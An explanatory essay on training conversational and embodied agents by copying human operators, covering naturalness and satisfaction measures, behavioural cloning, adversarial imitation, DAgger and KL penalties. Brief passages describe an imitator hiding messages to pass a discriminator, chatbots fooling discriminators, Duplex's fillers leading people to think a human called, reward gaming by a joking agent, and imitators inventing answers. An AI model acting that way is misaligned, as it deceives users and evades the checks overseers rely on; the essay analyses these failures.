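# Imitating human operators as a stand-in for naturalness and user satisfaction

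## Why naturalness and satisfaction are hard to measure, and why designers copy operators

Designers can train artificial agents that deal with people by recording human operators at work and training the agent to behave as they did. An operator is a person who already does the task the agent should learn, such as a support worker who answers chats or someone who steers a robot by remote control. The agent may be conversational, like a support chatbot or a voice on a phone line, or embodied, with a body to move, like a robot or a character in a virtual world. Designers copy operators largely because they want the agent to be natural to deal with and to satisfy its users, and nobody has found a good way to define either quality as something a training program can maximise.

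A passenger tells an airline's support chat that the airline has cancelled the flight home and that the next one lands too late for a connection, and asks for help. A good support worker looks up the booking, asks whether the passenger would rather leave earlier or go through another city, makes the change, and mentions a meal voucher the passenger hadn't heard of. Engineers who want a machine to do this usually frame the problem in terms of a policy and a reward. The policy is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that picks the agent's next utterance or action based on everything that has happened so far. The reward is a number that scores the result. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many trials to increase the reward, so the engineers have to decide how to score a conversation like this one.

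Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, trained a system that finds and books restaurants with this reward: plus 1 for completing the task, minus 1 for failing, and minus 0.1 for every additional turn. If the airline used the same reward and counted any new seat as success, a machine that took the first free seat would score higher than one that spent two turns asking about the connection. An engineer could add a bonus for the voucher and a penalty for asking twice for the booking number, but there is no obvious end to such additions, and each needs a weight. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, noted more generally that outside very simple and well-defined domains it is already hard to define a reward that produces the desired behaviour.

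A proxy is something measurable that stands in for a quality that is hard to measure. Task completion and a short chat are both proxies for good service. The behaviour of a good operator is also a proxy when designers use it as a standard for the machine to match.

### Two meanings of "natural"

Researchers who build synthetic voices have argued about the word "natural" for longer than most, because listening tests routinely ask people to rate it. *What is Naturalness?* (Pandey, Le Maguer and Harte, 2025) separates two meanings of the word. Human-likeness is how hard it is to tell the agent's behaviour from a person's, and appropriateness is how well that behaviour fits what people expect in the setting. The word "naturalness" is better kept for appropriateness, the wider idea, with human-likeness as a separate quality that may or may not contribute to it.

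Naturalness and satisfaction can differ in an ordinary phone call. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) give the example of a bored or curt representative, who may sound more human than an enthusiastic one without being the one customers prefer. They therefore measure conversational preference, meaning which of two agents a listener would rather talk to in a given conversation, separately from human-likeness. The gap can be even wider for robots. In *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation*, Bailly, André and colleagues (2025) point out that a robot or avatar needs a voice that matches its body, but not necessarily a human-like one.

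Definitions of naturalness differ. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* describes a 2025 framework by Nussbaum and colleagues that treats a prototypical human voice as the most natural possible and measures other voices by their distance from it. This gives researchers something definite to measure. But even human speech varies in how natural it seems. In *Rating Naturalness in Speech Synthesis*, Dall, Yamagishi and King (2014) found that listeners considered spontaneous conversational speech more natural than prompts read aloud.

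Raters also disagree about what "naturalness" means. In *Better Replacement for TTS Naturalness Evaluation*, Shirali-Shahreza and Penn (2023) ran an ordinary listening test, then asked the participants what they had taken the word to mean. The answers varied so much that the researchers proposed replacing the single naturalness question with a list of separate ones. A related paper, *How Should We Define Voice Naturalness* (Shirali-Shahreza, 2023), describes some of the listeners' definitions as contradictory. An average naturalness score may therefore be an average of answers to different questions.

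Designers understandably fall back on human-likeness, because "Which of these is the real person?" has a correct answer and "Does this suit the occasion?" does not. Bailly and colleagues object that even the human standard is less reliable than it seems, because testers compare the machine with a recording, which can't adjust to the listener's reactions from moment to moment as a live speaker does. The objection also applies to support transcripts, which preserve what one worker wrote to one passenger but not what the same worker would have written to the next.

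### Measuring satisfaction

Researchers can at least ask users about satisfaction, meaning the user's own judgment of how well the interaction served them. They usually do this with a survey in which users say how far they agree with one or more statements about the system, and they take the single answer or the average as the score. The alternative is to infer satisfaction from behaviour, such as whether users interrupt, start over or need many turns. Behaviour is easy to record but also easy to misread. Shi and colleagues found two systems whose conversations with people had almost the same average length, 9.48 and 9.44 turns. Users rated one the most efficient of the six systems in the study (4.46 out of 5) and the other the least (3.41). The researchers suspected that conversational habits differ, with some people giving all their requirements at once and others giving them one at a time.

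Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to join the two methods, with surveys deciding how much each measurable thing should count. Their formula is

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

The term κ (kappa) measures task success. To compute it, researchers list the facts that agent and user must exchange, such as departure city, destination and time, and check what the pair exchanged against a key. If P(A) is the share of matches and P(E) the share expected by chance, then κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Each cᵢ is a quantity to be minimized, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. N puts all these quantities on one scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The weights α and wᵢ are the values that best predict the users' survey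 answers in a linear regression.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with sixteen invented conversations with two train-timetable agents. Agent A confirms each detail with a yes-or-no question, while Agent B includes its confirmation in the next question. A gets more right (an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66), but it needs far more repair utterances (27 against about 10) and its users are less satisfied (2 against 3.5 on a scale of 1 to 6). The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. B scores higher overall, though the difference falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Invented data aren't evidence about real passengers, but the example shows that the less accurate agent can be the more satisfying one. It also shows that the method lets a designer find out how much accuracy matters to users instead of deciding it beforehand.

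Walker and colleagues describe their costs as reflecting both the efficiency and the naturalness of the agent's behaviour. Naturalness is therefore also one of several influences on satisfaction in the formula. Its weight must be estimated from data and could turn out to be small.

Once a researcher has fitted the weights, the formula predicts satisfaction without further surveys, so it can serve as a proxy. Its inventors warned against applying a fitted formula to other agents or tasks. They also conceded that κ treats all correct solutions as equal, so an agent that suggests the express train scores no higher than one that suggests the local. Nor does κ give credit for volunteering useful information, such as the airline worker's meal voucher.

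### Ratings that run together

Instead of using formulas, a designer could ask users to rate naturalness and satisfaction separately. The study by Shi and colleagues incidentally tests whether people can distinguish the two. The researchers trained six restaurant systems by reinforcement learning, each against a different simulated user, and then had 100 crowd workers try each one and rate it. The systems had different policies for choosing what to do next, but they all used the same sentence templates, written by human experts. On the face of it, their replies should have scored about equally on naturalness.

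| System trained with | Problem solved (0 to 1) | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Naturalness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules, retrieved sentences | 0.91 | 4.52 | 4.23 |
| Hand-written rules, generated sentences | 0.90 | 4.38 | 4.33 |
| Hand-written rules, template sentences | 0.81 | 4.29 | 3.96 |
| Learned behaviour, retrieved sentences | 0.82 | 4.23 | 3.99 |
| Learned behaviour, template sentences | 0.78 | 3.87 | 3.63 |
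| Learned behaviour, end-to-end model | 0.61 | 3.42 | 3.59 |

(The left-hand column describes the simulated user that each system practised on.)

Average naturalness scores for the six systems ranged from 3.59 to 4.33, a gap well outside the margins of error. They rose and fell with the other scores, and their correlation with average satisfaction was about 0.9. Shi and colleagues suggest that users were rating the system's overall performance and not its replies alone, and that a bad policy therefore made well-written sentences seem unnatural.

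If naturalness means fitting the context, then a perfectly grammatical question asked at the wrong moment is unnatural, and the crowd workers were right to mark it down. Either way, a high naturalness score may only mean that the system found people a restaurant. A correlation between naturalness and satisfaction also cannot by itself show that making an agent more natural will please users, since people may rate an agent as natural because they are pleased with it.

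The automatic measure was no better a guide. Five of the six systems succeeded more than 92% of the time with the simulated users they had trained on. The system with the highest automatic score came fourth on problems solved when people used it.

### Recording the operator

Even when nobody can score good service reliably, designers can collect examples from people who provide it. The technique for doing so grew out of a method for testing software that did not exist yet. Kelley (2018), in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, recalls coining the name "Wizard of Oz" around 1980 at Johns Hopkins University, for experiments in which a person secretly plays the part of the computer. Participants typed requests to a calendar program while Kelley sat behind a curtain. At first Kelley interpreted all the requests, and used what participants typed to build the program's dictionaries. After 16 trials the software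 recognised more than 90% of what people wrote. Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2024), in *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, trace the technique itself to 1971, when Erdmann and Neal used it to test the idea of a self-service airline ticket kiosk.

Kelley's program learned from what the users typed. A machine can also use the same log to learn to reproduce the wizard's replies to those messages. *Frames* (2017) is a collection of text conversations gathered for training dialogue systems in this way. Twelve participants worked in pairs over 20 days, with one of each pair playing the system and searching a database for the other. Similarly, in O'Reilly's *Brad Knox on creating a strong illusion of life*, Knox proposes having a human puppeteer control a robot character through many interactions, then learning a model of the puppeteer from the logs. He reasons that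 it is hard to write down why people do what they do, but that what they do "is going to be in the data."

Whether users know that the wizard is human affects the data. According to *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues with a Virtual Assistant* (2021), the wizard is hidden because people talk to machines differently from how they talk to each other, so only users who believe they are talking to a machine will behave as its future users would. A hidden wizard, however, has to act like a machine. When Schlögl and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had worked with the method, seven mentioned the difficulty of keeping the wizard consistent and nine complained of the delays that wizards cause. One described making an occasional error, as a real system would. A policy that copied such a wizard would be copying a person's imitation of a computer. *Frames* avoided this by telling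 users that they were talking to a human, as people who contact a staffed support line already know. The drawback is that these users behave as they would with a human, while users of the finished agent may behave differently.

### The case for copying first

None of this explains why a designer should copy operators rather than let people judge the machine's attempts, since human judges need no definition of good service. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, gives the most explicit answer. The group, which built agents that move and talk in a virtual playroom, began from the same difficulty as the airline, which is that what counts as a "useful" interaction is ambiguous and subjective. They accepted that human judgment gets round this difficulty, but objected that it teaches almost nothing to an agent that is just starting to learn.

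By information theory, a judge's verdict can carry no more information about the agent's behaviour than the verdict's own entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. If an agent succeeds half the time, each yes-or-no verdict carries up to 1 bit. If it succeeds once in 1,000 trials, the judge almost always says "no", so the verdict is highly predictable and carries at most about 0.011 bits. Such an agent needs about 1,000 trials on average to get one "yes". If each trial is a ten-minute support chat, that takes about 170 hours of human time.

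Judges could instead compare two failures and say which was less bad. The group granted that this gives the agent some direction, but expected progress to stall early because a beginner rarely reaches the situations that an expert tends to reach. How far the agent falls short of the expert depends on how differently the two act in those situations. An airline bot that cannot find the booking never gets to offer two alternative routes, so no judge tells it which offer was better. Copying avoids this problem because the recordings start in those situations, and an agent that acted exactly as the expert does would perform just as well.

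The argument is sound for an agent that starts from nothing, and it proves less than one might think about agents that do not. A language model has already absorbed a great deal of human writing, so its first attempt at a support chat is unlikely to fail 999 times in 1,000. That early training is itself a form of imitation, and imitation is more common than it looks: Christiano observes that translation systems copy translators and that voice transcription systems copy human transcribers. What the DeepMind group defended was copying as a starting point. They expected human evaluation to take over once the agent gave satisfactory responses reasonably often, and they assumed throughout that the person it copied was intelligent, cooperative and trying to do well. A designer who stops at the copy, and treats closeness to the operator as the measure of success, needs a good deal more to be true:

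1. The copy resembles the operator. It must act as the operator would have acted, including in conversations unlike any in the recordings.
2. Resemblance amounts to naturalness. Behaviour that suits a human support worker must also suit a machine in the same chair.
3. Naturalness brings satisfaction. An agent that fits the setting better must for that reason leave its users better served in their own eyes.

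Any of these can fail while the other two hold. A bot may pick up the support worker's friendly phrasing but miss the habit of checking the connection before offering a seat. It may copy the worker so well that it sympathises in the first person about missed flights, which passengers might find odd in a machine. Or it may be pleasant and fitting but have no authority to rebook anyone, in which case the passenger would probably be happier with a plain web form that let them choose from three flights.

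## How a copy of human behaviour takes the place of a reward

An airline that wants an agent to work like its support operators starts with chat logs, which record each message an operator wrote but usually contain no reliable score for how well the conversation went. Engineers can use these logs in four main ways, which differ in how much extra work they require from the operators and in how they measure the agent's similarity to a person. Suppose that when a passenger reports a cancelled flight, the airline's operators open with a plain answer 50% of the time, an apology 40% and a joke 10%.

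### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning trains the policy to predict what the operator did next. The training program takes a recorded chat, stops wherever the operator wrote something, and has the network assign a probability to each possible reply. It then adjusts the network so that the reply the operator actually sent becomes more probable. The quantity to minimise is

L = −E_human[ Σₜ ln π(aₜ | o≤ₜ) ]

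Here aₜ is the operator's action at step t, o≤ₜ is everything the operator had seen by then, π is the probability the policy gives to that action, and E_human is an average over the recorded conversations. A reply adds nothing to the loss when its predicted probability is 1 and a great deal when it is near zero.

An agent that gives the three openings exactly the operators' shares has an average loss of 0.943. One that expects a plain answer 90% of the time, an apology 9% and a joke 1% has a loss of 1.476. The difference, 0.533, is the KL divergence from the operators to the second agent, a measure of how far its distribution lies from theirs:

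KL(human ‖ agent) = E_human[ln p_human] − E_human[ln p_agent]

The first term depends only on the operators, so no change to the agent can alter it. The second, with its minus sign, is the cloning loss, so lowering the loss lowers the divergence by the same amount. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives the derivation for whole episodes. The probability of a whole conversation also depends on what the other party does, but those factors don't involve the policy's parameters and can be ignored, so the engineer needs no model of how passengers behave.

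The best possible loss in this example is known to be 0.943 only because the shares are invented. With real logs, nobody knows how unpredictable the operators are. A loss of 1.2 could come from a nearly perfect copy of varied operators or a poor copy of repetitive ones. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* notes that scoring an imitator by log probability makes it hard to tell when the copy is bad in absolute terms.

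The divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. With the human first, an agent that never joked would have an infinite loss, because operators sometimes do joke. A strange reply that no operator would send raises the loss only by taking probability away from real ones. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. If the policy can output only a single steering angle plus a fixed amount of noise, it minimizes this divergence by steering between the two, into the obstacle. A language model can assign probability to several distinct replies, so the airline's bot would not have to blend an apology with a joke. A robot with a simpler policy might well blend two gestures. Ke and colleagues argue that copying one of the expert's habits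 is enough for many tasks, and a passenger who has a single chat can't tell whether other passengers got the same opening.

Behavioural cloning requires only the operators' usual work, but a lot of that work must be on record. The agent never acts during training, so no passenger has to deal with a half-trained bot. But it learns only from situations that operators reached, and its own small errors can lead it into unfamiliar ones, where the errors may compound.

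### Adversarial imitation

Adversarial imitation trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the agent's behaviour from a person's, and rewards the agent for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as human. The method grew out of work on inferring a reward from behaviour. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) started from much the same difficulty as the airline. Both could drive, but neither believed they could write down how much weight to give a safe following distance relative to speed.

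Their method assumes that the driver's unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the lane the car is in and the distance to the nearest car. If the agent accumulates nearly the same amount of each feature as the driver does, it earns nearly the same reward under any weights of limited size, so nobody has to find the true ones. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Find the weights under which the human outscores every policy tried so far by the widest margin.
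2. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning to score well under those weights.

If the airline's bot apologised less often than the staff, the next round's weights would favour apologies. The procedure stops when no choice of weights lets the staff outscore the bot by more than a small margin.

One of the two researchers then drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style the driver mainly tried to avoid collisions, and in the "nasty" style to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm learned to imitate all five. The weight it found for collisions was −0.077 for the nice driver and +0.234 for the nasty one. The method will therefore reproduce whatever the demonstrator was trying to do, so the airline has to judge whether its operators are worth copying.

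Christiano, in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, writes that the "reward" in each round is really a classifier that separates the human from the agent, and that the method copies every quirk the features can measure. He adds that it can fail when the human does something the agent can't learn to do, such as sometimes collecting a star in a video game. The classifier then learns "if it collects a star, it's a human", and an agent trained to chase stars scores very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. Christiano's remedy is for the human to stop collecting stars. For an airline, that would mean asking operators to work in ways a machine can copy.

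Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced the fixed list of features with a neural network that can learn its own. In the general form of the method, as *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* sets it out, the discriminator D takes a situation s and an action a and outputs the probability that they came from a human. Its loss is

L_D = −E_human[ln D(s, a)] − E_agent[ln(1 − D(s, a))]

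Setting the derivative to zero for each pair gives p_human/D = p_agent/(1 − D), so the best possible discriminator is

D = p_human / (p_human + p_agent)

The agent's reward for each step is −ln(1 − D). Suppose the airline's agent currently opens with a plain answer 80% of the time, an apology 10% and a joke 10%. For an apology, D is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 and the reward is 1.61. For a joke, which the agent uses as often as the operators do, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. The reward for a plain answer is 0.49. The agent therefore shifts towards apologies. The engineer then retrains the discriminator on the agent's new behaviour, which changes the rewards. When the agent's shares match the operators', D is 0.5 for every opening and the rewards are equal. Throughout, the reward reflects only what operators do more often than the agent currently does, not whether the service is good.

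With an optimal discriminator, this procedure minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the human's distribution and the agent's, which compares each with the average of the two. The divergence stays finite even if one of them never does something the other does, such as joking. The distributions cover situations as well as actions, and the agent's situations result from its own earlier actions. The agent can therefore learn to steer a conversation back to situations operators usually encounter, which cloning never trains it to do.

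Ho and Ermon tested their adversarial method on nine simulated control tasks, copying computer-trained experts. On the hardest, a walking humanoid figure, cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while the adversarial method matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. On a simple reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations. The adversarial method needed no further help from the expert, but it took about as many practice trials as reinforcement learning with the true reward. For a support bot, those trials are conversations, which an airline would hesitate to hold with real passengers. Shi and colleagues' results suggest caution about using simulated users instead.

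The discriminator also limits how good the copy can be. Arbital's essay on human-imitators gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle that people always solve. A discriminator that can check solutions will catch an imitator that doesn't solve it, but an imitator that hides messages in its pictures of cats will pass if the discriminator can't detect them. A discriminator can also make the opposite error and reject a good copy. The DeepMind group warned that it may memorise the exact colour of a few pixels in a human recording and ignore what the people were doing. Chatbots that fool their discriminators without resembling people are also a problem in practice.

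### Correction by operators

An agent that has wandered into an unfamiliar situation could also simply ask an operator what to do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the operator at work and train a first policy by cloning.
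2. Let the policy run, and save the situations it reaches.
3. Have the operator state what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

Suppose the airline's bot asks for the booking number a second time and the passenger replies angrily. The logs may contain no example of this, because competent operators don't ask twice. Under DAgger, an operator reads the exchange and writes a reply that would repair it, and the next policy trains on that reply. Early policies tend to make mistakes that lead to situations later policies won't reach, so Ross and colleagues let the operator make some of the choices in the first rounds.

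Cloning and DAgger can use the same loss for disagreeing with the operator, but they average it over different situations. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) explains that cloning uses the demonstrator's situations, while DAgger uses the pool collected in all rounds so far. Ke and colleagues link DAgger to total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For the operators' 50/40/10 and an agent's 80/10/10, the total variation is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0) / 2 = 0.3.

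Operators have to do much more in this method than in the first two. They must be available throughout training, and they must say what they would do in a bad situation they did not create. The second task may be harder than it sounds, because a support worker who has never asked twice for a booking number has no habit to report and will have to guess.

Google used live supervision for Duplex, a system that phones restaurants and hair salons to make bookings. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) reports that engineers first trained its neural network on anonymised phone conversations. When they moved it to a new kind of task, experienced operators monitored its calls and could change its behaviour during a call. The supervision ended once the system performed "at the desired quality level". The announcement doesn't give an update rule, so Duplex resembles DAgger but may not be an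 instance of it. Duplex also shows that live correction still needs some measure of quality, since somebody had to decide when the calls were good enough.

After training ended, human operators still took over tasks that Duplex could not complete. Google told Android Authority that the bot made about 75% of the calls (*Google Duplex callers are sometimes actually humans (Updated)*, 2019). Another report, *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)*, suggested that Google might be using its human callers to produce training data for later versions.

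Google's engineers gave Duplex's synthetic voice "hmm"s and "uh"s, partly to cover the time the system spent processing. Leviathan and Matias say that in user studies the hesitations made conversations sound more familiar and natural, but they give no figures. The engineers also adjusted how quickly Duplex replied. It could answer a simple "hello?" in under a tenth of a second, but a longer pause before replying to a complicated sentence sometimes felt more natural.

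Many people objected to Duplex's hesitations because an "uh" normally means that a person is thinking, and so would lead whoever answered the phone to believe a human was calling. ITPro expressed the unease in a headline, *A look at Duplex, Google's creepy AI chatbot*. Google promised transparency in its announcement but left the form of disclosure to experiments over the following months. The user Duplex was booking a table for never heard the call, and could be perfectly satisfied even if the restaurant worker felt tricked.

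### The KL penalty

In the fourth method, the engineer does write down a reward, or trains a reward model on human judgments, and uses imitation to restrain the agent that pursues it. The agent maximises

E_agent[r(a)] − β · KL(agent ‖ human)

where r(a) is the reward for reply a. The constant β (beta) sets the price of straying from a policy trained on human behaviour. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what happens without the second term. The best policy is then to give the single highest-scoring reply every time, and this remains true even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best policy is

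p(a) = p_human(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The operators' shares remain, and the reward tilts them. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian inference, with human behaviour as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence that updates it.

Suppose the airline's reward is 1 for a plain answer, 0 for an apology and 2 for a joke, perhaps because passengers type "haha" after jokes and the reward model counts laughter as approval. With β = 1, the three openings get weights of 0.5 × e¹ = 1.36, 0.4 × e⁰ = 0.40 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74. Dividing each weight by their total, 2.50, gives the agent's shares.

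| Opening | Operators | Reward | Agent, β = 1 | Agent, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 50% | 1 | 54.4% | 8.4% |
| Apology | 40% | 0 | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Joke | 10% | 2 | 29.6% | 91.5% |

With β = 1, an agent that always joked would score 2 − ln 10 = −0.30, while an exact copy of the operators would score 0.70 and the best mixture 0.92. With β = 0.25, the agent that always jokes would score 1.42, very close to the best possible 1.45. One extra point of reward multiplies a reply's odds by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β = 1 and 55 when β = 0.25. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 therefore changes the best agent from one that resembles the operators to one that jokes with nearly every stranded passenger.

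The penalty puts the agent first in the KL divergence, the reverse of the order in cloning. If an agent dropped apologies completely and kept the other two openings in proportion, its penalty would be only 0.51β, although its cloning loss would be infinite. The penalty is infinite for any opening that no operator ever used, so if no operator has ever offered to rebook before asking questions, the agent cannot learn to do so, however large the reward. This protects passengers from nonsense that happens to score well, but it also rules out improvements that no operator has tried.

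Operators only have to supply the recordings used to train the reference policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this policy is usually the supervised model, which has already been trained to reproduce example responses. The penalty therefore measures distance from a copy of the operators' behaviour. If the copy learned a bad habit that no operator had, the penalty will help preserve it.

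*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) used a penalty of this kind for chatbots, with rewards based on signs such as positive sentiment in users' replies and the length of the conversation. The same objective is now standard for language models. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives one formula for training on human preferences and training on answers that a program can check, where only the source of the reward differs.

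Robot builders combine copying and reward too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a system called ConRFT that trains first on a mix of cloning and a reward-based method, then practises on real tasks with human help. The reward-based method alone did not produce a successful starting policy, which supports the DeepMind group's case for copying first. The survey also warns that later reward-based training can erode what a policy has already learned.

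### Copying only the best operators

Cloning treats every operator as equally worth copying. An airline would prefer to train on its best operators, and one customer-support assistant, whose effects economists later measured, learned from top performers. The engineer can do this without changing the training step, by removing the other chats from the data. But somebody has to decide which chats or workers are best, and that requires the outcome measure that copying was supposed to make unnecessary.

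*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that ordinary supervised copying is exactly equivalent to reward-weighted training in which every example has a reward of +1, and that discarding unsuccessful examples before copying is also a form of reward-weighted training. Suppose the airline keeps only chats that passengers rated five stars, and that five-star ratings go to 40% of chats with a plain opening, 30% of those with an apology and 60% of those with a joke. Jokes then rise from 10% of the openings in the training data to about 16%, and apologies fall from 40% to about 32%. Each opening's new share is proportional to p_human(a) times its chance of passing the filter. This is the formula for the KL penalty with that chance in place of exp(r(a)/β).

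Filtering works best where success is easy to recognise. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) includes filtered behavioural cloning as a comparison method. Researchers run a robot policy 30 times on a task, then train it further on the successful attempts. In a simulator, they can usually check whether the robot completed the task. Passengers' star ratings are a weaker guide, because they depend on the problem as well as the operator. An operator who mostly handles simple date changes may earn better ratings than a colleague who handles families stranded overnight. If the airline trains its bot only on the higher-rated operator, the bot will have very few examples of how to help a stranded family.

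## Theory: when the closest copy is not the best behaviour

Cloning, adversarial imitation, live correction and the KL penalty all reduce some measure of the difference between the agent's behaviour and the operators'. If that difference reached zero, passengers would get the same service an operator would have given them. It rarely does in practice, so the way the agent differs from the operators matters a lot. An agent that is close to a good operator by one of these measures can be useless even when one further away works well enough.

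### Unequal abilities

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, taking about 3 seconds. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but needs 10 seconds. It can also knock the pile over in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures.

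Anyone who wanted the blocks stacked would have the robot stack them slowly every time, but this behaviour scores worst of the three in this table on the usual measures of imitation.

| Robot's behaviour | Total variation | KL(robot ‖ human) | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | 1 | infinite | 0.69 |
| Stacks slowly 95%, fails 5% | 0.95 | infinite | 0.66 |
| Always fails | 0.95 | ln 20 ≈ 3.0 | 0.59 |

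Total variation is (0.95 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.95 for the robot that always fails and (0.95 + 0.05 + 1) / 2 = 1 for the one that always stacks slowly. Constant failure can tie with a sensible mixture on this measure, but the other two measures rank constant failure strictly higher. The cloning loss is infinite for all three robots because none of them ever stacks quickly. A robot can reduce only the part of that loss that comes from failures, which it does by failing more often.

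A discriminator also rewards failure more than slow success. Against a robot that always fails, the best discriminator assigns a failure a probability of 0.05/1.05 ≈ 0.048 of being human, which gives the robot a reward of about 0.049. A slow success gets no reward because no human has ever stacked the blocks slowly.

The infinities in the table are a little artificial, since a neural network trained on human behaviour gives some tiny probability to everything. If it gives slow stacking one chance in a million, the KL divergence for the robot that always stacks slowly is 13.8, still much worse than the 3.0 for the robot that always fails. Under a KL penalty with weight β, slow stacking beats constant failure once the reward for a finished stack exceeds 10.8β. So someone can fix the problem by writing even a crude reward for the result.

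The airline could face the same problem. Suppose operators solve 95% of cancelled-flight chats by rebooking the passenger in a system that the bot can't use, and in the other 5% they apologise and close the chat. The bot could take down the details and get a colleague to rebook the passenger within the hour. But no operator does that, so a bot that apologises and closes every chat would count as a closer copy of the operators.

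*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that learners often cannot do what their demonstrators do. A humanoid robot may be unable to jump high enough to dunk a basketball, and should learn a layup instead. A robot arm may bring a peg close to a hole but fail to insert it because it lacks the sense of touch that guided the person. The paper divides the gap between expert and learner into several errors. Better algorithms, more data or more practice can reduce all of them except the error caused by the learner's limits.

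They propose judging the learner against the best policy it can carry out. They also let it practise from situations that a weaker but similar machine has reached, which improved results on simulated control and movement tasks. In their analysis, a large set of mediocre demonstrations from a robot with the same body as the learner can be more useful than expert demonstrations the learner can't follow. For the airline, this suggests chats handled by trainees who did not yet have access to the booking system might teach the bot more than the best operators' chats.

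Christiano's remedy, which he calls "meeting halfway", is to have the demonstrator change. The version on Arbital involves Hugh, the human expert; Arthur, the learning agent; and Eva, the discriminator. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, as in ordinary adversarial imitation, while Hugh tries to pass for Arthur but must always complete the task. In the star-collecting game, Hugh can inspect Eva's rule, or just play and notice which behaviour distinguishes him from Arthur. Once he stops collecting stars, the engineers retrain Eva to find another difference. Eva has to train against all of Arthur's past strategies, because training only against the latest one could leave the two cycling through the same strategies.

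With the blocks, Hugh would slow down to 10 seconds. The robot could then match him exactly, and every distance in the table would fall to zero.

The remedy works only within the "intersection" of the two players' abilities, meaning the tasks that both can complete in ways Eva can't tell apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way of moving, although each of them can move. Eva must also be able to recognise success. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, warn that a classifier that can judge grammar but not content will train an agent only to write grammatical answers. An airline still needs some measure of good service to recognise when a booking problem has been solved.

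People already make this kind of compromise informally. Researchers tend to demonstrate tasks that current systems can manage, using methods those systems can copy. The hidden wizard who made occasional errors to pass for a computer was making a similar compromise. But an airline that asked its operators to work this way would give real passengers slower service to collect better data.

### Hidden information

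An operator usually knows things that the chat log leaves out. Suppose passengers ask whether the airline has shipped their delayed suitcases. The operator checks a baggage screen and always answers correctly, saying "shipped" 80% of the time and "not yet" 20% of the time. The log contains the questions and answers but not what the screen showed.

The policy with the lowest cloning loss says "shipped" to a random 80% of passengers, and a discriminator given only the chats can't distinguish it from the staff. The policy is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, and it tells four out of five passengers whose suitcases are still at the airport that their bags are on the way. A bot that always said "shipped" would be right 80% of the time but would be a worse copy. The honest reply, "I can't see that, so I'll pass you to someone who can", never appears in the log because operators never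 needed it. Chatbots trained on human conversations do invent answers of this kind.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that the first guess can also corrupt what follows. In its smallest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from recordings of the expert's choices and results. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks at random, as it should. But it then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because the expert always did. The correct probability is 50%.

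Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The model treats its own action as evidence about the world, when only an informed person's action would provide such evidence. The bot does the same after guessing "shipped". Its next sentence depends on a chat that now contains a statement that, in the logs, always came from someone looking at the screen. So it may well go on to say when the suitcase will arrive.

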